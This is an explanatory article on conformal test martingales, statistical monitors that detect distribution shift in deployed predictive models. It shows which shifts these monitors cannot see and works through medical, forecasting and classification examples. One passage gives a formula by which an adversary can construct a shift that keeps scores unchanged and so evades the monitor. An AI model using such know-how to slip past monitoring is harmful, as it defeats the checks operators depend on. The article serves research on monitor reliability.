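# Distribution shifts that conformal martingales cannot detect

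## How a conformal martingale looks for change

A conformal martingale, which some researchers call a conformal test martingale, is a statistical procedure for detecting, while data are still arriving, that the process behind them has changed. It turns each new example into a number between 0 and 1 and bets on that number. The bets are fair as long as the process has not changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The procedure matters most to people who run predictive models, because a model's error rates hold only while new data resemble the data it learned from. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) lists some everyday ways in which that resemblance breaks, such as a hospital replacing a scanner, a camera lens degrading, or people starting to ask a language model different questions. The procedure cannot detect some changes, including very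 large ones, because they never show in the numbers it bets on.

### Exchangeability and the ways it fails

A conformal martingale tests the hypothesis that a sequence of examples is exchangeable, meaning that its joint probability distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of two binary digits that come out as 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each and as 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the positions changes none of these probabilities, yet the digits tend to differ, so each carries information about the other. An infinite exchangeable sequence, however, behaves as if someone had picked a distribution at random and then drawn every example independently from it, by de Finetti's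 theorem.

In practice, exchangeability usually fails at a change point, after which examples come from a different distribution. An example is typically a pair, an input such as a photograph and a label such as "cat", and researchers name the change by the part of the pair that it affects. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, as when a clinic begins to see older patients but the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses. In label shift, some classes become more or less common but examples within each class look the same as before, as when flu cases increase during flu season. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the same input now has a different label, as when a bank tightens its rules and rejects an application that it would have approved last year. A monitor can also be designed to detect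 only one of these shifts. For example, the martingales in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) are designed to detect concept shift and disregard label shift.

### Scoring an example

Photographs have no natural order from ordinary to strange, so the procedure ranks examples by a nonconformity score, which is higher for stranger examples. In classification, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. For a picture of a cat, the score is 0.05 if the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.95, and 0.90 if it gave "cat" a probability of 0.10. In regression, where the label is a number, a common choice is the absolute error, the distance between the predicted and the actual value.

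Both scores require the true label, which often arrives late or never. Liu and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to monitor a number computed from the input alone, such as the classifier's confidence. Almost any score is allowed. Even a constant function satisfies the definition of a nonconformity measure, as Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) remarks in *Betting on Moments*, although it gives strange and ordinary examples the same score.

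A fixed score comes from a function that is set before monitoring starts and never changed, such as the error of a model that receives no further training, so an example gets the same score whenever it arrives. A retrained score comes from a function that the operator recomputes from all the data seen so far, so each new example can change the scores of old ones. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, used a retrained score on images of handwritten digits. They divided the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour with the same label by the distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label. A new digit can change the score of an image that arrived thousands of steps earlier by becoming its nearest neighbour. Retraining is valid only if the score function treats the data so far as an unordered collection. It also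 takes far more computation, which is why operators of large models mostly prefer fixed scores.

### Ranking the newest score

The bettor does not bet on the scores themselves. The next step replaces each score with its randomised rank among all the scores so far, the conformal p-value. For the n-th example,

p = (number of earlier scores above the newest + θ × number of scores tied with the newest, itself included) / n,

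where θ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A small p-value means that few earlier examples looked as strange as this one. Take four examples with scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, and suppose for easy arithmetic that θ comes out as 0.6 every time.

| Example | Score | Earlier scores above it | Range that p can take | p when θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.60 |
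| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.15 |

The fourth score, 0.9, is higher than the three before it, but being the highest of four isn't very unusual, and its p-value can lie anywhere below 0.25. After 99 smaller scores, the same 0.9 would have a p-value below 0.01. How far it exceeds the others doesn't matter, so a fourth score of 0.51 would have the same p-value.

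The method depends on the theorem that, if the data are exchangeable, the conformal p-values are independent of one another and uniform between 0 and 1. This holds regardless of the distribution of the data or the quality of the model.

Uniformity is the easier half to prove. In exchangeable data the newest score is equally likely to hold any of the n ranks, and θ spreads the p-value evenly over the slot of width 1/n that belongs to that rank. Independence is more surprising, because each p-value reuses the earlier scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by examining what each p-value depends on. The p-value at step 50 depends on which of the first fifty examples came last. The p-value at step 51 compares a new example with those fifty, and it would be the same if they had arrived in any other order. The later p-value therefore gives no information about the order of the first fifty,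 and so none about the earlier p-value.

### Betting against uniformity

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each p-value arrives, she chooses a betting function f, which is nonnegative on [0, 1], integrates to 1, and can depend on all the earlier p-values. When the p-value p arrives, her wealth is multiplied by f(p). Because f integrates to 1, a uniform p-value leaves her expected wealth unchanged, and because f is nonnegative, her wealth never becomes negative. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. A rule for making such bets is called a betting martingale, and the wealth it produces from conformal p-values is the conformal martingale.

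One possible bet is f(p) = 0.5 p^(−0.5), the ε = 0.5 case of the family ε p^(ε−1) with ε between 0 and 1, which Fedorova and colleagues trace back to the first work on the subject. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2.24. Five such values in a row multiply it by about 56, and six by 125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Over the four examples in the table, her wealth would fall to 0.52 times its starting value.

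When the p-values are uniform, this bet shrinks wealth by about 18 per cent per example in a typical run, while rare lucky runs keep the average wealth at 1. A long period without change therefore leaves the bettor with very little, and she needs many favourable p-values after a late change to recover her losses.

Ville's inequality gives the wealth the bettor must reach before the operator should believe that something has changed. In a fair game that starts from 1 and never goes negative, the probability that wealth ever reaches C is at most 1/C. A bettor who plans to stop on reaching C has an expected final wealth of at most 1, and a higher probability of reaching C would push that expectation above 1. An operator who accepts a false-alarm probability of α therefore sets the alarm threshold at 1/α. For α = 0.01 the threshold is 100, and the six p-values of 0.05 would have set off the alarm.

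By Ville's inequality, the operator can check the wealth after every example for as long as the monitor runs, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm remains at most α. A conventional test repeated every day at level α would raise false alarms far more often than that. The inequality does not guarantee that an alarm will follow a real change, or limit how long one might take.

How quickly a conformal martingale detects a change depends partly on the betting function. The function 0.5 p^(−0.5) gains only from small p-values, so the martingale would shrink after a change that made the scores unusually low. Fedorova and colleagues instead estimate the density of the p-values seen so far and use it as the next betting function. A popular strategy, the Simple Jumper, switches among bets that are linear in p, and it can miss a change that alters the spread of the p-values but leaves their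 mean at one half. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved polynomial bets to detect such changes. Both methods make better use of p-values that have already stopped being uniform.

### Where the method came from and what it is for

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the procedure in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (2003) and tried it on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a dataset known to be somewhat uneven. One of their martingales multiplied its starting capital by more than 10^18. Fedorova and colleagues later ran their own martingales on the same 9,298 digits. With the digits in their original order, one martingale finished at 2.0 × 10^10. After a random shuffle, which makes any finite dataset exchangeable, the final values were about 0.01.

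Researchers most often propose using conformal martingales to decide when a model needs retraining. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the quality grade of white wines from chemical measurements, then streamed about 1,100 more white wines followed by 1,599 red ones. When the score was the signed prediction error of a random forest (an average over many decision trees), the martingale's wealth began to climb soon after the first red wine and reached the order of 10^70. With the absolute error, it grew more slowly, and in one of three runs it stopped growing at around the 2,000th wine.

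Vovk and colleagues explain the stall by saying that red wine had become the new normal. Each p-value ranks the newest score among all past scores, including those from after the change. Suppose there are 1,000 scores before the change, and every score after it is higher than all of them. The tenth new score has a p-value below 0.01, but the thousandth can have a p-value as high as 0.5.

Much of the work of 2026 tries to prevent this contamination by ranking every new score against a fixed reference set. The independence theorem then no longer holds, since p-values that share one reference set depend on each other. Liu and colleagues apply a penalty to each bet that covers the uncertainty in the reference set. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), the bettor instead bets against the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones.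 *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also uses a fixed reference set, with a martingale that monitors safety classifiers. Its false-alarm rate is nominal, since it depends on a condition that the paper leaves unproved, and experiments support it only for the stream lengths tested. For users who want the standard tool, the software library in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes a ready-made martingale.

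### What reaches the bettor

When an example arrives, a conformal martingale uses a score function to reduce it to one number and then ranks that number among the other scores. The bettor stakes her wealth on the rank, without seeing the example or its score.

The bettor has to bet on p-values rather than on the data themselves. In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry notes that a bettor who sees the full data has only trivial martingales, whose value never changes. Whatever data have arrived so far, the next example could come from any of a very wide range of distributions, and a bet that is fair under all of them can only return the stake. The p-value avoids this problem because it is uniformly distributed under every exchangeable distribution of the data. The bettor therefore sees a year of medical scans only as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and she cannot expect to profit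 from a change in the scans that leaves those numbers independent and uniform.

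## Why a shift that preserves the scores cannot be detected

An invisible shift is a change in the data after which the conformal p-values remain independent and uniform. Hallberg Szabadváry calls the distributions before and after such a change an A-cryptic pair, where A is the nonconformity score. Most known invisible shifts preserve the distribution of this score over examples from the stream. If the examples are independent and the score is fixed, every shift that preserves this distribution is invisible, however large it is.

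### From equal scores to uniform p-values

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves in a few lines that a score-preserving shift cannot be detected. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, though their distribution may differ from step to step, and that the score A is fixed and A(z) has the same distribution at every step.

1. The score of an example depends on that example alone. The examples are independent, so the scores are independent too.
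2. The scores all have the same distribution by assumption. They are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and so exchangeable, even though the examples themselves are not.
3. The formula for the p-value uses only the scores and the random numbers θ. One can therefore treat the scores as the data and let each number serve as its own score. The theorem that exchangeable data give independent, uniform p-values then applies to them.

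The bettor's wealth after n examples depends only on the first n p-values, so an invisible shift does not change the probability distribution of the path of her wealth, including the moment when it first reaches any given level. The probability of an alarm is therefore still at most α. The probability of an alarm after a real change is called the power of the test, and here it never exceeds the false-alarm rate. With a threshold of 100, the operator has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever getting an alarm, even if the stream runs for a million examples after the change.

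No betting function can improve on this. Access to the scores themselves would not help either, because their joint distribution is also unchanged.

Changing the alarm rule doesn't help. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes two common rules, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, for conformal p-values. CUSUM raises an alarm when wealth has grown by a factor γ from any earlier value. Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the ratios of present wealth to each earlier value and raises an alarm when the sum reaches γ. Both rules allow false alarms but guarantee that the average wait for one is at least γ examples. After a shift that preserves the scores, the alarm times have the same distribution as in an unchanged stream, so any alarm that follows the change does so by chance.

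Better betting rules help when a shift changes the score distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas start a new bet at every step, so that some bets still have their full starting money when a late change occurs. In one of their simulations, the scores moved from a normal distribution with mean 0 to one with mean 1.2 after 2,000 examples. An ordinary conformal martingale raised no alarm in the next 10,000 examples, while the restarted version typically needed about 35. If the score distribution had stayed the same, both would have received uniform p-values and gained nothing.

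### Almost every score has invisible shifts

In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry left open which scores allow invisible shifts, and suggested that such shifts might be rare or even impossible for flexible models such as random forests and neural networks. For a fixed score and independent data, invisible shifts exist whenever the score gives different examples the same value.

Suppose a temperature forecast is always wrong by 1 or 3 degrees, and the score is the absolute error. The score doesn't depend on the sign of the error, so probability can move between positive and negative errors of the same size without changing the distribution of scores.

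| Forecast error | Score | Probability before | h | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.30 | −2/3 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.20 | +1 | 0.40 |
| +3 | 3 | 0.25 | +1 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 |

The score is 1 in half of cases and 3 in the other half, both before and after the change, so the monitor cannot detect it. But the average signed error grows from 0.1 to 1.2 degrees, which makes the forecast badly biased.

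The general method, shown in the column h, is to multiply the density of the examples before the change by 1 + h, where h lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero among examples with the same score. The new density is never negative, because h is at least −1, and it integrates to 1, because h averages zero overall. The score distribution stays the same because h only moves probability among examples with equal scores.

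A suitable h can be built from any property that some examples with a given score have and others lack, such as a positive forecast error. If an example has the property, h is 1 minus the share of examples with the same score that have it. Otherwise, h is minus that share. The resulting shift makes the property more common without changing the distribution of scores. This construction fails only if the score already determines whether each example has the property, so a fixed score with no invisible shifts must determine everything about the example, apart from events of probability zero.

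Practical scores give many inputs the same value. A random forest gives the same output over whole regions of its input space. A neural network's score is normally a continuous function of its inputs, and no continuous function of two or more real variables can give every input a different value. Such models therefore have exact invisible shifts when the score is fixed and the data are independent. It is plausible that these shifts seldom occur by accident, because the gains and losses of probability must cancel at every value of the score. If they almost cancel, the score distribution changes slightly and the bettor has a small advantage, but she may need a very long time to raise an alarm.

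An adversary can do this balancing deliberately. Hallberg Szabadváry gives a formula that starts from any target distribution, provided it produces all the scores that occurred before the change. The adversary multiplies the target's density at each example by the old frequency of that example's score and divides by the score's frequency under the target. Suppose she wants forecast errors of +1, −1, +3 and −3 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20. The score would then be 1 in 20 per cent of cases, down from 50 per cent. She multiplies the first two probabilities by 2.5 and the last two by 0.625, which gives 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. These probabilities restore the old score distribution. Of all the distributions that do so, this one is closest to her target in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart.

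A score can be one-to-one. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 1 turns the pair 0.123 and 0.456 into 0.142536. Different pairs get different scores, but the order of the scores has little to do with how strange the pairs are, so the bettor would not know in advance which p-values to bet on. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a one-to-one score in their strongest optimality theorem, together with a procedure that learns from earlier p-values which ranks to favour.

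### Whether uniform p-values imply equal scores

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots* states that a shift in independent data is invisible "if and only if" the score distribution stays the same. Its proof covers only the "if" direction, and Hallberg Szabadváry describes the reverse as beyond the scope of a short paper. Whether the reverse is true depends on how much of the stream one considers.

In a stream of two examples, the p-values can be uniform and independent even when the score distribution changes. Suppose the first score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second comes independently from one with mean 0 and variance 4. The difference between them is symmetric around zero, so the second score is equally likely to be the higher or the lower of the two. Its p-value is therefore uniform and independent of the first p-value, although the standard deviation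 of the scores has doubled.

The coincidence no longer holds when a third score with variance 4 is added. The first score comes from a narrower distribution than the other two, so it lies between them with probability 0.44, compared with 0.33 for exchangeable scores. The third p-value therefore falls in the middle third of the unit interval with probability 0.28 instead of 0.33.

Conversely, if the stream continues forever and all the p-values are independent and uniform, the score distribution did not change, even if the data distribution changed after a single example. Every ordering of the scores is then equally likely, so the first score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores that follow the change. By the law of large numbers, the share of those later scores that lie below the first one converges to the first score's percentile in the new score distribution. This percentile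 must therefore be uniformly distributed, which is possible only if the first score also comes from the new distribution.

This result concerns the exact distribution of the p-values, and a difference in that distribution may be too small to detect. If the change comes after T examples, those T examples are the only evidence about the old distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this limits every detector, conformal or not. If a detector's false-alarm probability is at most α for every distribution in a broad class, then for any fixed T there are changes within that class that it detects with probability at most α, or arbitrarily close to α. The changed stream differs from an unchanged stream of the new data only in its first T examples, however long the detector runs.

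Detection gets easier as the run before the change grows. After thousands of scores with variance 1, a score with variance 4 has a p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1 about 41 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for uniform p-values. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas calculate the effect on the whole record of p-values. Let Δ be the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of such a p-value and that of a uniform one, here about 0.16. After T old examples and r new ones, the record departs from uniformity by about Δ × r/(T + r), provided r is small compared with T but large compared with √T. With 10,000 old examples and 1,000 new ones, this is about 0.015, while chance alone produces gaps of around 0.01.

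If the scores have no ties, Δ is zero only when the score distribution has not changed. A bettor with a suitable bet can therefore detect any change in the score distribution after a long enough run. In this case she would need to bet on the spread of the p-values, because their mean remains one half.

### When the examples depend on one another

The proof requires independence as well as a constant score distribution. Suppose each score is 0 or 1, equally often, and repeats the previous score with probability 0.9. The score distribution never changes, but consecutive p-values usually fall in the same half of the interval, because once the past contains about equal numbers of each score, a 1 produces a p-value in the lower half and a 0 produces one in the upper half. The bettor can bet that the next p-value will fall in the same half as the last, using a betting function equal to 1.8 on that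 half and 0.2 on the other. In a typical run, her wealth grows by about 44 per cent per example, reaching 100 times its starting value after about 13 examples.

A stream can have an obvious pattern that a conformal martingale cannot detect. Suppose a camera photographs cats and dogs in strict alternation, and the classifier's scores have the same distribution for both animals. If the photographs are otherwise independent, the scores are independent draws from one distribution, so the p-values are uniform. If a coin toss decides which animal comes first, the photographs also depend on one another, because the first animal determines the order of the rest, but the p-values are still uniform.

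In both streams, detection depends on the joint distribution of the scores. Dependence among the examples cannot be detected if it affects only features that the score ignores, but it can become detectable when it makes one score useful for predicting the next. The theory in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots* covers only independent examples, and Hallberg Szabadváry leaves dependent streams to an extended version.

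### Scores that the operator recomputes

Retrained scores all depend on the same collection of data, so they are not independent and the proof above does not apply. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry conjectures that it is harder for a shift to go undetected when scores are retrained, because new examples enter the collection after the change and may upset the balance that an undetectable shift requires. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this idea speculative.

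The conjecture is false for a large family of retrained scores. Suppose the score depends only on a summary of the example in question and on the unordered collection of all the summaries so far. Suppose also that the summaries remain independent draws from one distribution throughout the stream. Then the p-values are independent and uniform, however often the operator retrains. If we treat the summaries as the data, they are exchangeable and the procedure is an ordinary conformal procedure, so the basic theorem holds. A fixed score is the special case in which the summary is the score itself.

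Suppose each example is a house with floor area x and price y, and its score is the distance of its price from the average of all prices so far. The scores then depend only on prices. Suppose also that larger houses cost more than smaller ones at first and less after a change, while the overall distribution of prices stays the same. A model that predicts price from floor area would now be wrong about almost every large house, yet the martingale would behave exactly as if nothing had happened. It would also miss any other change in floor area that leaves the prices as they were.

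The same limitation applies when an operator freezes most of a neural network and retrains only its last layer, a common way to save computation. The summary is then the frozen layers' output together with the label. The martingale cannot detect a shift that preserves the joint distribution of the output and the label, whatever the last layer learns.

The lemma does not settle the conjecture for scores that use the whole example, such as the distance between raw images. With such scores, new data can change the ranks in ways that no summary captures, and there is no general proof or disproof.

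An operator also cannot solve this problem by letting the score learn from past examples without restriction. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 1 for a new value and 0 for a value that has appeared before. With continuous data, the newest example always scores 1 and all the earlier ones score 0. The p-value of the hundredth example is then always below 0.01, even if the distribution has not changed, so anyone betting on small p-values would soon raise a false alarm.

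### Why the bettor cannot watch the data directly

The bettor cannot recover what the score discards by watching the data directly, because her only fair martingales would then be constant. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this for sequences of zeros and ones.

Coin flips illustrate the reason. Suppose that after three heads in a row the bettor makes a bet that turns a wealth of 1 into 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails. The bet is fair if the coin is fair. But a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time also produces exchangeable flips, and under that coin her expected wealth is 1.16. She would profit on average from a stream in which nothing had changed, and the false-alarm guarantee would fail. In general, if a bet multiplies her wealth by a on heads and b on tails, fairness requires pa + (1 − p)b = 1 for every probability of heads p, which holds only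 if a and b are both 1. Allowing bets that lose on average does not help, because pa + (1 − p)b must still be at most 1 for every p. Both a and b must then be at most 1, so her wealth can never grow.

Ramdas and colleagues prove the result by a more general argument, which also explains why it covers every kind of change. If a process has no expected gain under either of two distributions, it has none when the data switch from one to the other partway through, even if the time of the switch depends on the data so far. Switching coins at every flip can produce any distribution over sequences of zeros and ones, including a sequence fixed in advance. A process that has no expected gain under any constant coin therefore has none under any distribution over these sequences.

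Bhattacharyya and Ramdas extend the point to changes in arbitrary data. If a nonnegative process uses the full data and has no expected gain under any unchanged distribution in a suitable class, an alarm based on it detects a change at a fixed time with probability at most α. The same bound holds for a conformal martingale on invisible shifts, but here it applies to every change in the class.

A conformal bettor's bets need to be fair only to someone who has seen nothing but the earlier p-values. Suppose the first score is so high that 99 per cent of scores fall below it. Someone who knew this would expect the second score to be lower, and would bet that the second p-value lies between 0.5 and 1. The first p-value does not reveal this, because the first score is compared only with itself, which makes its p-value equal to θ. Given only that p-value, the second is uniform. Seeing only the p-values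 keeps the bettor's bets fair, but it also prevents her from detecting shifts that preserve the scores.

Another way to use the full data is to give up the martingale property. Ramdas and colleagues use an e-process, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, under every exchangeable distribution. Raising an alarm when the process reaches 1/α still keeps the false-alarm probability at most α, but the process does not have to be fair at every step.

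Their e-process is a fraction. The numerator is the probability of the observed flips under a mixture of Markov chains, in which each flip can depend on the one before. The denominator is the probability of the same flips under the coin with a fixed bias that fits them best. The best-fitting coin gives the flips at least as high a probability as the true coin does, so the fraction never exceeds the one with the true coin in the denominator. That second fraction is a martingale under the true coin, so the e-process is valid. But nobody can compute that martingale and bet with it, because the true coin is unknown.

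An e-process of this kind uses the order of the data directly. Suppose it is applied to the labels in the stream of alternating cats and dogs, with strict alternation, starting with the right animal, in the numerator. It then doubles with roughly every photograph and passes 100 at the seventh, while the conformal martingale on the scores does not grow. In the stream where each symbol repeats the last with probability 0.9, the mixture of Markov chains grows at a long-run rate of about 44 per cent per symbol.

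The e-process also fails to detect some alternatives, because its numerator covers only certain ones. In the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, a 0 is followed by a 1 as often as by another 0, and the same holds for a 1. The sequence therefore resembles fair coin flips when each flip is compared only with the one before it, and the e-process falls to zero. An e-process for chains that look back two flips does detect it, and Ramdas and colleagues show how to average over chains of every lookback length. But the construction requires data with a finite number of possible values. To use it on photographs, an operator would first have to reduce each one to a symbol from a finite list, and two different distributions of photographs can produce the same distribution of symbols.

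## Class swaps and label changes that leave the scores alone

When the examples are independent and the score is fixed, a shift that preserves the score distribution never shows in the p-values, but it can still matter a great deal to the people who use the model. Such a shift preserves the distribution of any quantity calculated from the score alone, but it can change the distribution of any other quantity. This is because the construction in the previous section can make a property more common whenever the score does not determine which examples have it.

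Conformal prediction, the parent method of conformal martingales, produces a prediction set for each input, containing every label whose score is at or below a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold from past scores so that the sets contain the true label in, say, 90 per cent of cases, a percentage called the marginal coverage. A set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at or below the threshold, so a shift that preserves the score distribution also preserves marginal coverage.

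The examples below concern quantities that have no such protection. They are invented, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Unless stated otherwise, the score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.

### Class frequencies swap

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict whether a patient has an illness from one measurement x. The measurements are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of −1 for healthy patients and +1 for ill ones. The model gives illness a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), so it predicts illness whenever x is positive. Then an epidemic raises the share of ill patients from 10 to 90 per cent. Within each group the measurements have the same distribution as before, so this is a pure label shift.

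Let m be x for an ill patient and −x for a healthy one. The score is then 1/(1 + exp(2m)) for every patient, and m has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 in both groups. Ill and healthy patients therefore have the same score distribution, so changing the proportion of ill patients doesn't change the overall distribution of scores.

The model is wrong when m is negative, which is true for 15.9 per cent of patients in each group. The table shows the effect on 1,000 patients.

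| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 900 |
| Predictions of illness | 227 | 773 |
| Correct predictions of illness | 84 (37%) | 757 (98%) |
| Predictions of health | 773 | 227 |
| Correct predictions of health | 757 (98%) | 84 (37%) |
| Wrong predictions | 159 | 159 |

Before the epidemic, a doctor could trust the model when it cleared a patient but needed a second test when it predicted illness. Afterwards, 63 per cent of the patients the model cleared were ill. A doctor who kept to the old routine would send those ill patients home untreated.

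The epidemic also changes how many patients with a given predicted probability are ill. The model's formula is correct only if half of all patients are ill. When the true share is 10 per cent, half of the patients to whom the model gives a 90 per cent probability of illness are ill. After the epidemic begins, 98.8 per cent of such patients are ill.

Some measures of the model's quality do not change. It still detects 84 per cent of ill patients and clears 84 per cent of healthy ones. ROC analysis compares these two rates at different cut-offs, so it depends only on how the measurements are distributed within each group. This is why *Testing for concept shift online* treats a change within the classes as the more worrying kind.

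The total error rate stays constant only because the model is equally good at both classes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that under label shift the error rate is a linear function of the class frequency. Its slope is the difference between the two classes' error rates, which is zero here. They also give an example of a benign label shift, in which class 1 falls from 70 to 30 per cent of the data and the class centres lie four units apart instead of two. With a symmetric model like the clinic's, the share of class 1 calls that are correct would then fall only from 99 to 95 per cent, so a swap matters less to the user when the classes overlap less.

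Their simulations also include a harmful label shift that does change the scores. The centres are again two units apart, but the model is the best one for a stream in which class 1 makes up 25 per cent of the data. It misclassifies 33 per cent of class 1 and 6 per cent of class 0, so when class 1 rises to 75 per cent, the total error rate grows from 13 to 26 per cent. The score was the total probability of the labels that the model ranked above the true one. It was zero for every correct prediction, so the share of nonzero scores doubled with the error rate. Yet when the shift came after 100 examples from the old distribution, only a small fraction of the 50 simulated martingales detected it. The short record before the change probably explains this, since the score distribution did move.

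With two classes, a change in their frequencies preserves the overall score distribution only if both classes have the same score distribution. With three, the overall distribution can stay the same even if the classes have different ones. Suppose class A always has a score of 0.2, class B always has 0.6, and class C has each of these half the time. If the frequencies of A, B and C go from 40, 40 and 20 per cent to 20, 20 and 60 per cent, half the scores are still 0.2 and the other half 0.6.

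### Two classes exchange their miscoverage

In the next example, the class frequencies stay the same but the examples within each class change. A hospital uses a model to detect fractures in X-rays, and half the patients have a fracture. A new scanner blurs hairline cracks but also removes the shadows that used to resemble them. The two effects happen to match, so patients with and without a fracture exchange score distributions.

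| Score | Fracture, before | No fracture, before | Fracture, after | No fracture, after | All patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 42% | 42% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 10% |

With a threshold of 0.3, the prediction sets miss the true label for 10 per cent of all patients, both before and after the change. This miscoverage rises from 2 to 18 per cent among patients with a fracture and falls from 18 to 2 per cent among the rest. In every 1,000 patients, 500 have a fracture, and the number whose sets leave it out rises from 10 to 90. The number of healthy patients whose sets contain only "fracture" falls from 90 to 10. Missing a fracture is usually the more dangerous mistake, and the hospital now makes it more often.

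A pure label shift cannot alter class-conditional coverage, which is the coverage within one class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives this for any fixed score, using the fact that each class keeps its own score distribution. The paper checks it on simulated data with 10 and 60 classes, where sets calibrated separately for each class stayed near the intended 90 per cent coverage. If a class's coverage changes under a fixed threshold, as it does in the hospital, the examples within that class must have changed. Label-conditional p-values, which rank an example only among others with the same label, would make this exchange detectable.

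A rare class can lose all its coverage without changing the overall score distribution, provided its frequency is no higher than the total miscoverage. Suppose the class makes up 5 per cent of the stream and every class begins with 10 per cent miscoverage. If all the rare class's scores moved above the threshold, its prediction sets would never contain the true label. Total miscoverage would still be 10 per cent if miscoverage in the other classes fell to 5.3 per cent. The whole score distribution would stay the same if the rare class swapped its low scores for high scores from the other classes.

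### Two minor labels change places

*Testing for concept shift online* illustrates label shift with patients who have a cold, flu or Covid-19. Suppose a group of patients has symptoms that do not distinguish the three, and a model gives each patient probabilities of 0.6 for a cold, 0.2 for flu and 0.2 for Covid-19. At first the true shares are 60 per cent cold, 30 per cent flu and 10 per cent Covid-19. Then flu recedes and Covid-19 spreads, and the shares become 60, 10 and 30 per cent.

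The score is 0.4 for a patient with a cold and 0.8 for any other patient. Both before and after the change, 60 per cent of the scores are 0.4 and 40 per cent are 0.8. The model's accuracy stays at 60 per cent because it always predicts a cold. The prediction sets don't change either, because any threshold that includes flu also includes Covid-19.

But a doctor may use a separate test to rule out a cold and then treat the more likely of the two remaining illnesses. Before the change, 75 per cent of the patients without a cold had flu. Afterwards only 25 per cent had it, so a doctor who kept treating for flu would be wrong three times out of four.

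The swap is invisible because the model gives flu and Covid-19 exactly the same probability. If it gave them 0.21 and 0.19, their scores would be 0.79 and 0.81, and the swap would raise the frequency of the highest score from 10 to 30 per cent. The size of the gap doesn't matter, because the p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores. After a long run of data from before the swap, the p-values of Covid-19 patients would fall in the lowest tenth of the unit interval and those of flu patients in the next three tenths. A betting function equal to 3 on the lowest tenth, 1/3 on the next three tenths and 1 elsewhere would be fair, and in a typical run after the swap it would multiply the bettor's wealth by 100 in about 21 patients.

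A real model's probabilities vary from patient to patient. A conformal martingale still cannot detect the swap if flu patients and Covid-19 patients have the same score distribution, even if no two patients receive the same probabilities.

### Accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero

The error rate stayed the same in the examples so far, but it can change when there are three or more labels. Suppose a company's model sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and technical problems. Before the change, it gives every message probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for those labels, in that order, and every message is about billing. After the change, it gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and every message is about delivery.

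| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for billing, delivery, technical | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| True label | Billing | Delivery |
| Score of the true label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model's top choice | Billing (right) | Billing (wrong) |
| Prediction set at threshold 0.6 | Billing | Billing, delivery |

Every score is 0.6 throughout, so each p-value is the random number θ. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero, while the model's confidence in its top choice rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The prediction sets still always contain the true label, but they now hold two labels instead of one. A set at this threshold contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4, so it can't hold more than two. At a threshold of 0.9, a set could hold up to ten.

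Only some measures of probabilistic accuracy detect the change. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, depends only on the score, so it stays the same in every such shift. The Brier score, a squared-error measure, has several versions for more than two classes, and Podkopaev and Ramdas compare three of them. The version that uses only the true label's probability is 0.36 both before and after the shift, while the version that uses all the probabilities rises from 0.27 to 0.36.

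### What the usual score fixes

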